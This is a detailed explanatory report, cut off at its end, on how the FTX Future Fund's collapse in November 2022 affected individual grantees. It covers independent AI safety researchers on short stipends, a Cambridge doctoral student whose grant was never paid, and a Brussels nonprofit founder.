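# How the FTX collapse affected independent AI safety researchers and individual grantees

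## How individuals came to depend on the Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 and ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the source of its money, went bankrupt. One of its main focus areas was AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its money went to organisations, but it also made many small grants to individuals. Some of these grantees were independent researchers with no post at a university, company or research organisation, for whom a grant could be their whole income.

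Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. He had pledged to give away his entire fortune, which Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, put at more than $22 billion at one point. The Future Fund was part of his FTX Foundation. When it launched, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle manage $1 billion. Nick Beckstead was the fund's chief executive, and "leopold" is the forum name of Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of his three colleagues at the time.

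The launch post named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main donor and three of his business associates as the other large donors, so all the money depended on the same group of companies. But when FTX ran into trouble in November, one person who had spoken to a few others wrote online that many people had assumed the fund's committed money was already held in a separate entity.

### Three ways to get a grant

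A person could get money from the fund by applying to its open call, by catching the attention of its staff, or through a regrantor, an outsider with a budget from the fund for recommending grants.

The open call ran from 28 February to 21 March 2022. The fund's website described freeing talented people from their jobs or studies to work on long-term problems, and when a reader of the launch post asked whether such people could apply for themselves, Beckstead said they could. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. Few of the accepted applications were for small grants to cover living costs. Only six were for under $50,000, and the average was about $380,000. In June the fund had no plans to run another call in the next couple of months.

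The grants that staff found themselves were larger still. There were 25, worth about $73 million in total, or nearly $3 million each on average, and three were under $50,000. So from late March, the only realistic way for someone to get a few months' living costs from the fund was to be noticed by a regrantor. The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, and people were already debating that policy that summer.

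### How a regrant worked

The fund began with a trial group of about 20 regrantors. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and gave each a budget between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with more budgets near the bottom of that range than the top. It set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months, ending in the autumn. Several dozen other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budget of their own.

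A regrant started when a regrantor thought that a person or project deserved money. leopold and Beckstead (2022) wrote in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* that regrantors had to come up with their own ideas and handle all communication with the grantee. Regrantors could recommend people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. Aschenbrenner told one questioner that a diverse network helped make a regrantor effective.

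The regrantor then sent the fund a recommendation. Staff presumed in its favour and looked for reasons to refuse, rather than assessing it from scratch. They checked for four problems: that the project might do harm, that the regrantor had a conflict of interest, that the grant would have bad effects on the surrounding community, or that it fell outside the foundation's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Beckstead and colleagues reported that they typically reviewed and approved a submission within 72 hours. The fund then arranged the grantee's payment.

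The regrantor therefore never held the money, so if a grant stalled between approval and payment, the grantee could ask the regrantor for advice, but the regrantor could not pay the grant.

Speed was a large part of the attraction. In one case from the June update, a regrantor came across a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. Beckstead and colleagues presented this as a success, and at the time it was one. It also shows how a person could come to depend on the fund, by giving up an ordinary salary for a quickly approved grant.

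Grantees had some reason to expect more money later, though they had no promise of it. The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether it later supported the projects they had started, and in June its staff guessed that the programme "should probably continue in some form". More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so the regrants up to then probably came from a few dozen people.

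### The figures of June 2022

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 168 were regrants, worth about $31 million. The table shows the breakdown by size that Beckstead and colleagues published, with percentages calculated from it. They rounded dollar amounts to the nearest million, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Size of grant | All grants | Money | Regrants | Money |
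|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 (45%) | $2M (1.5%) | 110 (65%) | $2M (6%) |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 (39%) | $20M (15%) | 47 (28%) | $7M (23%) |
| $500,000 or more | 41 (16%) | $109M (83%) | 11 (7%) | $23M (74%) |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 168 | $31M |

The Future Fund's 119 grants under $50,000 made up 45% of its grants but only about 1.5% of the money. Of these, 110 came through regrantors and averaged roughly $18,000. The fund's grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, was worth almost $14 million, seven times as much as the 119 small grants together. Dollar totals therefore mostly reflect grants to a few dozen organisations and hide most of the people the collapse affected.

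AI was the largest area for regrants, with 60 worth about $11 million. The average of about $183,000 is a poor guide to what a researcher received. One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, an organisation building a research assistant on top of language models. If the fund counted that regrant under AI, as the grant's purpose suggests, the other 59 averaged about $100,000, and some of those also went to organisations.

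Beckstead and colleagues did not break the AI regrants down by size or type of recipient, so the number that went to individuals is unknown. They did describe two groups of grants that were clearly for individuals. The first included more than 30 grants for talent development and career transitions, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000 depending on the length of the work and the person's seniority. These included $37,500 for AI safety research and $42,600 for salary and computing costs in alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The second included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mainly in AI safety. Twenty such grants would cost between $60,000 and $400,000, at most 0.3% of what the fund had awarded. The two groups may overlap, so they can't be added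 together to get a total of 50 people.

The 119 small grants also do not represent 119 individuals. One regrant of $30,000 paid for prizes at a computer vision conference, and another small grant, of $25,000, went to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness. The small grants also leave out the law graduate, whose $175,000 grant for biosecurity falls in the middle row of the table. They are a rough stand-in for individuals, though probably the best that the public figures allow.

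The fund's public lists recorded what it had agreed to give, and some of that money was never paid out. The best evidence is in FA Magazine's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, a reprint of a Bloomberg News article from late November 2022. Bloomberg tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website. The Centre for Effective Altruism told Bloomberg that it had never received its $14 million. MITRE, a research organisation, had decided against finalising a $485,000 grant and had asked the fund to take it off the website. The 262 grants are therefore approvals, and the June figures don't show how many of the 119 small ones the fund had paid.

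The June figures also predate the collapse by months. Kahn reported that the fund put its awards at $160 million as of 1 September, about $28 million more than in June. The fund updated its public list quarterly, and an update was due when FTX failed. Regrantors' budgets were to expire after the six-month trial, which gave them a reason to send in their remaining recommendations by early autumn. As the crisis broke, an online commenter wrote that the fund had just finished a large round of regrants and that many people had approval but no money yet. No public document gives the number of people most exposed in November, but if the commenter is right, they were disproportionately people missing from the June figures.

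### November 2022

Payments had stopped by 9 November, according to second-hand evidence. An online commenter wrote that at least one person had heard from the fund that payouts were on hold.

The team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dated the resignation to Thursday the 10th, while Kahn dated it to Friday the 11th. Time zones probably explain the difference. The post is stamped 2:04 on the 11th, which was still Thursday evening in the United States if the forum used universal time.

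FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He denied it, but a jury convicted him in November 2023.

After the resignations, the people who had approved the grants no longer worked for the fund. The team set up an email address and offered to answer grantees' questions as best they could in a personal capacity. Regrantors could not speak for the fund either, because they had never been its employees.

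An unnamed person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid, according to FA Magazine. The 119 small grants in the June figures would have made up only about 2% of that sum, even if none of them had been paid.

### Where this left an individual grantee

When the money stopped, an individual grantee could be in one of three positions.

Some had been approved for grants that the fund had not yet paid. Their losses depended on what they had already done in reliance on the money, such as leaving a job or starting the work. A decision within 72 hours did not guarantee prompt payment. FA Magazine lists a Harvard undergraduate whom the fund offered $30,000 in April but never paid. The article does not explain the delay, and one case cannot establish how common such delays were.

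Others had been paid in full and had spent part of the money. They worried about a clawback, a legal demand to return money that a company paid out before it went bankrupt. They had to decide whether to keep living on the rest or leave it untouched in case somebody asked for it back.

The rest had been paid and were relying on a renewal. Nobody had broken a promise to them, and they might have had no unspent money to worry about, but the funder they expected to apply to next was gone. This kind of loss is the hardest to trace because grants lists don't record applications that people only meant to make. At least one organisation's case is documented. The founder of Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on misinformation, told Bloomberg that after a first grant of $500,000 it had heard it could expect as much as $30 million in 2023, and had drawn up detailed plans for spending it. An individual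 would have been hoping for far less money, but would have had much less time to replace it. Someone who began a six-month grant in June 2022 would have needed new funding by December.

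## Alignment researchers on short stipends and where they went

There is little record of people who were waiting on a renewal, but the Future Fund published lists of its grants and regrants with a sentence or two about each. A few entries named individual AI safety researchers, most of whom received a stipend to cover living costs for a few months.

### Eight people from the fund's lists

A copy of the lists dated 27 July 2022 has 112 entries, of which 46 are regrants. Seven entries are for AI safety research by people listed without a university or company. That count leaves out academics such as Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley, whose project got $800,000, and people whom the fund supported to run events, write teaching materials or advise students.

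Three of the seven are Thomas Kwa, with $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, Andi Peng, with $42,600 for four months of salary and computing costs, and Peter Hrosso. Hrosso's $230,000 was for training language models to represent the probabilities of different answers in a prediction market, and it was far larger than a typical stipend. The other four grants were:

- $50,000 for six months of AI safety research
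- $46,000 for an undergraduate's salary, computing costs and scholarship while working on the safety of language models
- $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley
- $28,000 for research on how cryptography might help AI safety

An eighth person, Evan R. Murphy, had a $30,000 regrant for six months of independent research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The regrant is missing from the July copy, so the fund may have listed it later. Without Hrosso, the seven grants average about $37,500.

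These eight are not typical of the individuals the fund supported, because the July copy leaves out most of the people with the smallest grants. It has 13 regrants under $50,000, or 12% of the number the fund had approved by mid-June, and 33 larger ones, or 57%. The smallest regrant on it is $25,000, so the summer grants to students are all missing. The gap between 12% and 57% is so wide that it probably reflects what the fund chose to publish, though the copy may also be incomplete, since it lacks a $200,000 regrant that the FTX Future Fund (2022) had publicised in June.

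### When the stipends ran out

The lists don't give start dates. The fund named Kwa and Peng in its June update, so it had approved their grants by mid-June. The table shows when each grant of known length would have ended if it began on 15 June or on 27 July, the date of the copy. Either date could be wrong, particularly for Murphy.

| Regrant | Per month | End, if begun 15 June | End, if begun 27 July |
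|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, three months | $12,500 | 15 September | 27 October |
| Peng, four months (includes computing) | $10,650 | 15 October | 27 November |
| Unnamed researcher, six months | $8,333 | 15 December | 27 January |
| Murphy, six months | $5,000 | 15 December | 27 January |

On these dates, Kwa's three months had ended before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Peng's had ended or nearly ended. The summer in Berkeley was presumably over too. If the unnamed researcher's six-month, $50,000 grant began on 27 July, 77 of its 184 days remained when FTX failed. If the fund had paid everything up front and the researcher had spent it evenly, about $21,000 would have been left.

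A researcher paid up front kept the stipend but lost the likely next one. A researcher paid in instalments, or late, could also have lost part of the current stipend, but the lists don't include payment terms.

The prospects for renewal looked good in June. The FTX Future Fund had topped up the budgets of some very active regrantors who had spent everything, so a regrantor who liked a researcher's first three months might have had money for another three. But the fund planned to review the whole programme after the trial, so a researcher whose money ran out in January could not have known in July whether regrants would still exist.

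How much grantees lost also depended on who else might fund them. The obvious alternative for a small grant was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had no connection to FTX despite the similar name. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, counts 327 grants paid out, worth $12.16 million in total. That is about $37,000 each, almost the same as the average for the seven researchers. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% of those it did not reject at first glance.

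Let p be the chance that the Future Fund would have renewed a researcher's grant, and q the chance that another funder would have accepted the same person. If the two decisions were independent, the collapse reduced the researcher's chance of getting money from at least one of them from p + q − pq to q, a loss of p(1 − q). If q was 37.4% and we assume p was 50%, that chance fell from about 69% to 37%. A researcher with some results to show may have done better than the average applicant, but q itself may have fallen after November because former FTX grantees were now competing for the same money.

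One researcher, who is not one of the eight, wrote about this uncertainty in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*. They had spent the five months studying mathematics and machine learning as well as alignment. The author encouraged others to apply for similar grants but added, "I don't know how FTX might or might not affect future funding."

### Three careers after the grants

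Kwa, Peng and Murphy have all left enough of a public record to follow.

Kwa went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley. In an undated forum profile, he says he is a research contractor there, doing alignment research with Vivek Hebbar's team. He later moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and worked on its estimates of how long a task they can complete. In 2026 he was still writing about the limitations of that research.

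The date Kwa joined MIRI is missing, so it is unclear whether the collapse contributed to his move. His three months of funding probably ended by late October, so he would have needed other work or money around then even if FTX had stayed solvent. The collapse cannot explain the move if he was already at MIRI by that time, but a lost renewal might have played some part if he joined in the winter.

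Peng had been a doctoral student at MIT since September 2020, so she was never strictly an independent researcher. In April 2022, before the collapse, she won a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. According to the timeline on her website, she presented two workshop papers in December 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. That month she also co-organised a workshop on aligning robots' representations with those of humans. In February 2023 she received a master's degree, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest remaining funder of AI safety, awarded her a fellowship.

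The fellowship is the only change in Peng's funding soon after the collapse. It might have filled a gap that FTX left, or might equally have been an ordinary award to a doctoral student whose work fitted the funder's interests. Peng lists it without comment. She then interned at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, and passed her qualifying exams in November 2023.

Peng joined Anthropic, one of the frontier labs that train the most capable AI models, in May 2024, 18 months after FTX failed. According to MATS's undated biography, *Andi Peng*, she was leading national security safety evaluations there while still a student at MIT. By January 2026 she had co-founded Humans&, a start-up that raised $480 million in its first funding round, according to Futurism. Her stated reason for this later move was unrelated to FTX: she disagreed with Anthropic's emphasis on training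 its model to work autonomously.

Murphy's record comes closest to what an outsider might see if a grantee lost a renewal. Murphy worked as a software engineer at Google and various start-ups for 11 years before moving to AI safety. Murphy's forum posts include a long analysis of interpretability from May 2022 and co-written research on whether language models plan beyond their immediate task. The latter was posted on 5 December 2022, 24 days after the bankruptcy, so the research did not stop immediately. Murphy made ten posts in 2022 and one in March 2023, then none until February 2025.

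Murphy moved from interpretability to governance, where much of the work is published as papers and policy recommendations. Murphy was still commenting on language model research in February 2023, and clarified that comment in June, although the list of posts alone might suggest that Murphy had run out of money and left. A bibliographic database lists papers under *Evan R. Murphy* from 2024 onwards, including one on risk management for high-risk AI. Later papers cover thresholds for intolerable risk, standards for general-purpose AI and, in January 2026, AI-enabled cyber threats.

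In one version of the biography, Murphy also writes, "My work is currently self-funded." The sentence is undated, but it follows a mention of the Conditioning Predictive Models agenda, which other researchers published in February 2023, so Murphy probably wrote it after the collapse. Murphy does not say why there was no outside funding, or whether anyone had refused a renewal. Eleven years of a software engineer's salary may have made self-funding possible, whereas a recent graduate without savings would have had to find work sooner.

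By February 2025 Murphy was a technical researcher at UC Berkeley's AI Security Initiative and a board member of AI Governance & Safety Canada. Tech Policy Press' *Evan R. Murphy* gives the Berkeley title as non-resident research fellow. Academia is therefore the nearest category, but the title does not show whether the post is salaried.

The table groups people by their clearest destination after the grant.

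| Destination | People | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 1 | Peng: Anthropic from May 2024, later co-founder of a start-up |
| Safety nonprofit | 1 | Kwa: MIRI, later METR |
| Academia | 1 | Murphy: UC Berkeley, non-resident, after a period of self-funding |
| Still independent | 0 | |
| Left the field | 0 | |
| Not traced | 5 | Hrosso and the four unnamed researchers |

"Not traced" means only that this report does not establish the person's later work. It is not evidence that they left the field, and some of the five may well have public profiles.

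None of the three traced researchers mentions FTX in the biographies that record these moves. People seldom use a professional biography to explain a grant they didn't get, so the sample provides no first-person evidence about whether the collapse changed anybody's plans.

### ChatGPT arrived in the same month

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Interest in AI rose sharply, and AI companies and new safety organisations were hiring over the following months. A researcher who took a job in early 2023 might have done so because a grant ran out, because a much better job appeared, or both.

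In an undated comment, Murphy wrote that Google seemed to be driving competition in AI because OpenAI's work threatened its search and advertising business. Another undated comment by Murphy noted that Anthropic had recently hired one of the people who coined the term "deceptive alignment", the idea that an AI system might behave well in training just to avoid being changed. So at least one frontier lab was recruiting well-known alignment researchers, but the comment does not show how many openings suited someone with only a few months of grant-funded work.

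Some later employers also did not exist in their present form in November 2022. METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in 2023. Humans& is newer. Kwa and Peng could hardly have planned at the time to join either one, and a renewed FTX grant would probably have run out long before they joined.

The dates help a little to distinguish the two causes. If someone took a job because they lost a renewal, the move should come near the end of the old grant, between September 2022 and January 2023 for most of these researchers, plus a few months for job hunting. Peng's move to Anthropic falls far outside that period, but her Open Philanthropy fellowship and the start of the long gap in Murphy's posts fall inside it. Kwa's move to MIRI may also fall inside it. A job application sent before 8 November would be good evidence that FTX did not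 cause the move, but people rarely publish those dates.

A better test would compare the Future Fund's grantees with similar people whose money came from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees would suit this, since their grants were about the same size and ChatGPT affected their prospects too. If both groups moved into labs at the same rate, new job opportunities would be the more likely explanation. If the FTX group moved sooner or more often, the lost renewals probably mattered. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Long-Term Future Fund grantees had also lost a possible future funder and faced more competition for their own renewals. It would also need career histories for dozens of people in each group, far more than the three traced here.

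Losing a renewal could also lead some independent researchers to join a lab and others to leave AI safety for ordinary software jobs. A count of moves into labs would not include those who left the field.

### Why people who left are harder to find

People who stay in AI safety are easier to trace because they write papers, appear on staff pages and update their profiles, as Kwa, Peng and Murphy all did. Someone who goes back to software engineering has little reason to announce it on an alignment forum.

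*I'm leaving AI alignment* is a rare exception, written before the collapse. The author had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post calls funding "the main requirement, because it enables everything else". The author blamed nobody else for how things had gone and urged readers to stay in the field. Independent researchers were evidently leaving before FTX had anything to do with their funding, though the same departure in early 2023 could easily have been blamed on the collapse.

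Outdated profiles also make it harder to trace where people went. The MATS biography still places Peng at Anthropic, and Kwa's older profile has him at MIRI. Both went on to other work in AI, so the mistake is harmless here, but a similarly outdated profile would make someone who had left the field appear to have stayed.

Of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees, 52 asked for no public report on their grants, according to Bergal and colleagues. Those grants averaged about $27,000, compared with roughly $39,000 for the rest. If the Future Fund's grantees felt the same way, this would be another reason its list has so few small grants.

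A table of destinations can greatly understate how many grantees left the field if those who left are harder to trace. Suppose that 70 out of 100 grantees stayed and 30 left, and that a researcher could trace 80% of those who stayed but only 20% of those who left. The researcher would find 56 people still in the field and six who had left. About 10% of the traced grantees would have left, compared with 30% of all grantees.

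Three of the eight people here have been traced. All three continued to work on AI, though one changed specialism and another eventually went to a start-up. It is unknown what the other five did, so anywhere from zero to five of the group may have left the field. The group is also unusual because it includes students and Hrosso, whose grant was large, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of independent researchers in general.

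## A Cambridge doctoral student whose grant had not been paid

Someone whose grant had been approved but not paid could lose all of it, unlike a researcher who had already received a stipend. The best-documented case is Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge, counting on $158,000 from the Future Fund. Howcroft (2023) reported his case for Reuters in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, published in April 2023, five months after FTX went bankrupt. She does not link his research to AI safety, but a doctoral student in AI safety would have faced the same bills and deadlines.

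### From October to February

Kettnaker won a grant from the Future Fund to cover his tuition fees and living costs. He began the PhD in October 2022 and expected it to take four years. The fund had not paid him by November, but he thought the money would come in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he saw the news about FTX, he did not realise at first that it affected him. Then, he told Howcroft, "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked".

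His college, which Howcroft does not name, gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. The deadline was 81 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. He found none, asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

The student suspended his studies, which Cambridge calls intermission, and could in principle return, though Howcroft describes him as having been forced to drop out. This account comes from him. The university did not respond to Howcroft's request for comment and has not publicly explained how firm the deadline was or whether anyone offered him help.

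Leaving when he did may have saved Kettnaker some money. According to the University of Cambridge's *Exemption from the University composition fee*, a student who intermits normally owes the fee for any term in which they study for 21 days or more of Full Term, the teaching part of the term. Full Term began in mid-January that year, so only about 15 days of it had passed when he left. His college may have chosen the end of January for that reason, though this is a guess based on the dates.

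### What the grant would have paid for

Kettnaker's tuition cost about £27,000 a year and his stipend was to be £18,000, so he needed about £45,000 a year, or about $56,000 at the exchange rate Howcroft used (about $1.25 to the pound). The $158,000 grant would have covered about 2.8 of the four years.

The gap was smaller than this suggests, because Cambridge charges full-time PhD students fees for nine terms, or three years, and then usually exempts them while they write up. Three years of fees and four years of living costs come to £153,000, whereas the grant was worth about £126,900 at Howcroft's rate.

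She does not give the exchange rate at the time of the award, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column of the table shows the rate, in dollars per pound, at which the grant would have covered each budget exactly. At a lower rate, some money would have been left over.

| Budget | Cost | Share covered at $1.25 | Shortfall at $1.25 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of fees and living costs | £135,000 | 94% | £8,100 | $1.17 |
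| Three years of fees, four of living costs | £153,000 | 83% | £26,100 | $1.03 |
| Four years of both | £180,000 | 70% | £53,100 | $0.88 |

The grant is so close to the first budget that Kettnaker and the fund may have had three years in mind. Cambridge used a three-year budget too, at least for students who started the year after him. On the university's *Financial undertaking form*, full-time applicants multiply their first-year costs by the length of the course, and the university's *A guide to your offer and its conditions* says to count a PhD as three years for this purpose. The guide also warns that many PhD students take longer and have no funding for some or all of the fourth year. A grant that ran out before Kettnaker finished his doctorate would therefore not have been unusual.

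By February he had probably incurred costs of about £15,000, or nearly $19,000, far less than the $158,000 he had been promised. This estimate assumes £9,000 for a third of a year's fees and £6,000 for four months of living costs at £1,500 a month. Howcroft does not report whether the student had paid the autumn fees, how he had been supporting himself, or what he had turned down to go to Cambridge. If he had turned down a job or a funded place elsewhere, it could easily have been worth more to him than the £15,000.

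### How he could start without the money

Cambridge asks students to show that they can pay for their course before it admits them. Its *Terms of Admission* (2021), which applied to Kettnaker's year, required applicants to promise that they had at least the minimum funds for the whole programme. The university asked the following year's entrants to upload a signed letter from the funder if they had an outside award, stating the amount for each year, the start and end dates, any conditions and the funder's details. A real grant from a fund that later collapsed could have passed this check without the student having received any money.

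Under the same guide, applicants starting in October had to meet their conditions by 31 July. If Cambridge had the same deadline in 2022 and Kettnaker used the grant to meet the financial condition, the fund had approved the grant by the end of July and still had not paid it more than three months later. The Harvard undergraduate had waited even longer. Howcroft does not explain why Kettnaker had not been paid, and the payment may always have been scheduled for the end of term.

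It also mattered when his college wanted its fees. The University of Cambridge told the next year's entrants to pay their college at or before arrival and warned that some colleges might want the whole first year's fees at once. Practice varies between colleges:

- St Catharine's College's *Postgraduate finance info* asks students who do not qualify for the home rate to pay the full year before they arrive.
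- Downing College's *Fees and charges* puts the deadline at the beginning of each term.
- Girton College's *How and when to pay*, which covers 2026–27, puts a postgraduate's full fees on the November invoice.

These rules are recent and may differ from those of 2022, but billing Kettnaker at the end of term was evidently quite lenient. If his college had insisted on £27,000 in September, the problem would have come to light before he started. He could then have asked to defer his place, or withdrawn before registration without owing course fees. The later bill gave the grant more time to arrive, but it also meant he had begun the course and was running up costs when FTX failed.

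Waiting for the money also exposed him to currency risk. The University of Cambridge suggests that students with foreign money consider converting it to pounds at the start of their course, in case it loses value, but Kettnaker had no dollars to convert. If the pound had risen by 10% before the fund paid him, the grant would have bought about 9% fewer pounds, and the university would not have made up the difference.

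### Why Cambridge did not have to replace the grant

The fund had promised the money to Kettnaker, and under the admission terms he was responsible for making sure he could pay. If a student could not meet the financial undertaking, neither the University of Cambridge nor the college would provide support, and the university could withdraw the student from the course. The terms made no exception for a student whose funder had gone bankrupt. Under the same terms, paid work was restricted and students were not to depend on it for essential income.

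Churchill College's *Financial* page similarly warns new postgraduates that there is usually no more financial help once they arrive. Some hardship funding is available to postgraduates, but the Cambridge students' union's *Information Guide on Finance* notes that the university expects them to have budgeted for their whole course. A hardship fund might have got Kettnaker through a late payment, but it is unlikely that one would have covered £45,000 a year.

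Cambridge was still free to help him. His college let him stay for most of the winter and keep his place, and it could also have waived some fees or found him a scholarship. But he had no right to any of this help, which depended on the college's money and goodwill.

Applying for a new scholarship was hard in the middle of the year. The University of Cambridge told the next year's entrants that full funding was only for people applying to start a new course and that the deadlines were very early. The Cambridge Trust, which awards scholarships at the university, similarly requires applicants to be intending to start a course and to have applied for admission by the funding deadline, according to its *Eligibility for postgraduate funding*. The Trust's *Applying for postgraduate funding* says that applications stay under consideration until the end of an awards period. So a student who lost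 a grant in November could not simply join the competition for awards that began in January.

If the same rules applied in 2022, Kettnaker would not have qualified for these scholarships because he had already started his doctorate. To compete for one, he might have had to give up the place he was trying to save and reapply for the following October, without knowing whether Cambridge would readmit or fund him. He could still look for money outside the university, but he had under three months to find it.

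Even a student with a partial scholarship might not have been able to increase it. The Cambridge Trust's *Trust Guidelines for Scholars* (2025) rule out larger awards for students whose sponsors fail to honour a financial guarantee. The guidelines were published three years after the FTX collapse, but they describe a problem very close to Kettnaker's.

He could not easily pursue the Future Fund either, as its staff had resigned and FTX was bankrupt. FTX's representatives declined to tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation was part of the bankruptcy proceedings, so five months after the collapse an unpaid grantee could not be sure which organisation to ask for the money.

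### Whether he returned

It is unclear whether Kettnaker resumed the doctorate or what he did instead. His place was on hold until the end of the 2022–23 academic year, so if he returned, it was probably in October 2023.

By then he would have needed more money than the fund had originally promised. A student who intermits still owes fees for the same number of terms. If he had paid for one term, the remaining eight would have cost £72,000. Another 44 months of living costs would have brought the total to £138,000, or about $172,000 at Howcroft's rate. The University of Cambridge also warned that students who intermitted might face higher fees when they came back.

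### Other students and university researchers

*Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants*, posted on the philosophy news site Daily Nous the day after the fund's team resigned, warned that the collapse also threatened grants for some philosophy projects. Most of these projects concerned AI, effective altruism or humanity's long-term prospects.

Howcroft tried to measure the university grants using announcements on the Future Fund's website, which had since been deleted. She found at least 20 researchers with grants of more than $100,000 each at top universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge. University-linked research projects had received more than $13 million in total, roughly a tenth of what the fund had awarded by June 2022.

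The 20 researchers were not all in Kettnaker's position. Some may have received all their money by November, and others probably had university salaries. A professor whose grant fell through might have had to cancel a project or let an assistant go, but would normally still have been paid. Kettnaker lost the money for both his tuition and his rent. His grant was large enough that he may have been one of the 20, but Howcroft does not list them.

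Her $100,000 threshold also leaves out most small grants to students. One US student, who had been paid and was trying to return the money, told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. The student based this on how many people were in online groups and forums.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the fund's count of 119 grants under $50,000 by mid-June, not all of them to individuals. If the fund had kept making the same number of small grants per dollar, it would have made only about 144 by 1 September. The student could be right only if the fund made far more small grants in the autumn or many students received its money through other organisations, both of which are possible. The forums may also have included people who were still waiting for a decision or had joined out of interest.

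One of the bullet points above Howcroft's article refers to "drop outs" in the plural, but Kettnaker is the only one she describes and the only student she names. The US student asked for anonymity, perhaps because FTX could still demand the money back. Kettnaker faced no such demand because the fund had never paid him. Students who lost unpaid grants may have been freer to talk than those who had received the money, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

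## People who had changed country or left a job because of a grant

Kettnaker's college held his place, but a grantee who had resigned from a job or moved abroad might have had nothing to go back to. The fullest account of a move comes from Markus Amalthea Magnuson, a web developer who was setting up a nonprofit in Brussels when FTX failed. He ran the Altruistic Agency, a one-person service that gave free technical support to effective altruism organisations, and did not do AI safety research. His income, his plans to hire people and his basis for living in Belgium all depended on one grant that the Future Fund had not yet paid.

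### A salary, two hires and a residence requirement

Magnuson started the agency in January 2022, after more than 15 years as a developer. His first grant came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that serve the movement. By the end of June he had helped about 45 organisations and individuals with jobs such as fixing email problems, building websites and auditing security. Some worked on existential risk, others on animal advocacy, climate or mental health. He estimated that he had saved them at least 900 hours, or about 20 each. He had more requests than he could handle.

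Magnuson had run the agency as a sole proprietorship, but he wanted a proper nonprofit so that he could hire staff. He was living in Amsterdam and decided to set up the new organisation in Brussels and move there himself. The EU, NATO and many nonprofits are based in the city, and he thought its effective altruism community had room to grow. The Infrastructure Fund supported the plan with a second grant, which Altruistic Agency's website dates to July 2022, to cover the cost of setting up the organisation and Magnuson's time. The Future Fund did not prompt or pay for the move, but he was counting on its money for the following year.

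A Future Fund regrantor who had worked with Magnuson on a client's project suggested that he write a proposal. Magnuson worked on it over the summer with advice from the regrantor and other technologists. He planned to hire a developer and a director of operations, both full-time, and to become executive director himself. The new foundation would give him an employment contract and a salary, and the job would also meet the requirements for residency in Belgium.

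On Wednesday 9 November he received confirmation that the Future Fund had stopped its payouts. His account is the only first-hand evidence for that date. He had lost the money for the two hires, his own salary and the job that was meant to satisfy the residence rules. In an online appeal for funding published within days, he wrote that he had to start fundraising again "just to solve my own income situation, if nothing else".

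He did not say that he would have to leave Belgium. Self-employment might have been another way to qualify for residency, although he would have needed paying clients. He also did not mention offering either of the two jobs to anyone, so the hires were probably still only planned.

One reader asked why the agency didn't charge for technical support. Magnuson replied that he would most likely start charging after some free hours, with most clients paying less than the market rate and larger ones paying the full rate. He was wary of charging because about 70% of his clients would otherwise have tried to fix their problems themselves, which he considered a huge waste of time. He also pointed out that his clients' money often came from the same funders as his own, so fees would have given him only limited protection from the collapse.

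### Why no money had reached him

Belgium has two kinds of foundation, private and public-benefit, and Magnuson and his legal consultant had chosen the public-benefit kind. A notary has to draw up the statutes for both, but a public-benefit foundation must also apply to the Ministry of Justice, which checks its purpose (Forrest and Houben, 2024, *Belgium Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*). It becomes a legal person only on the date of the royal decree that recognises it.

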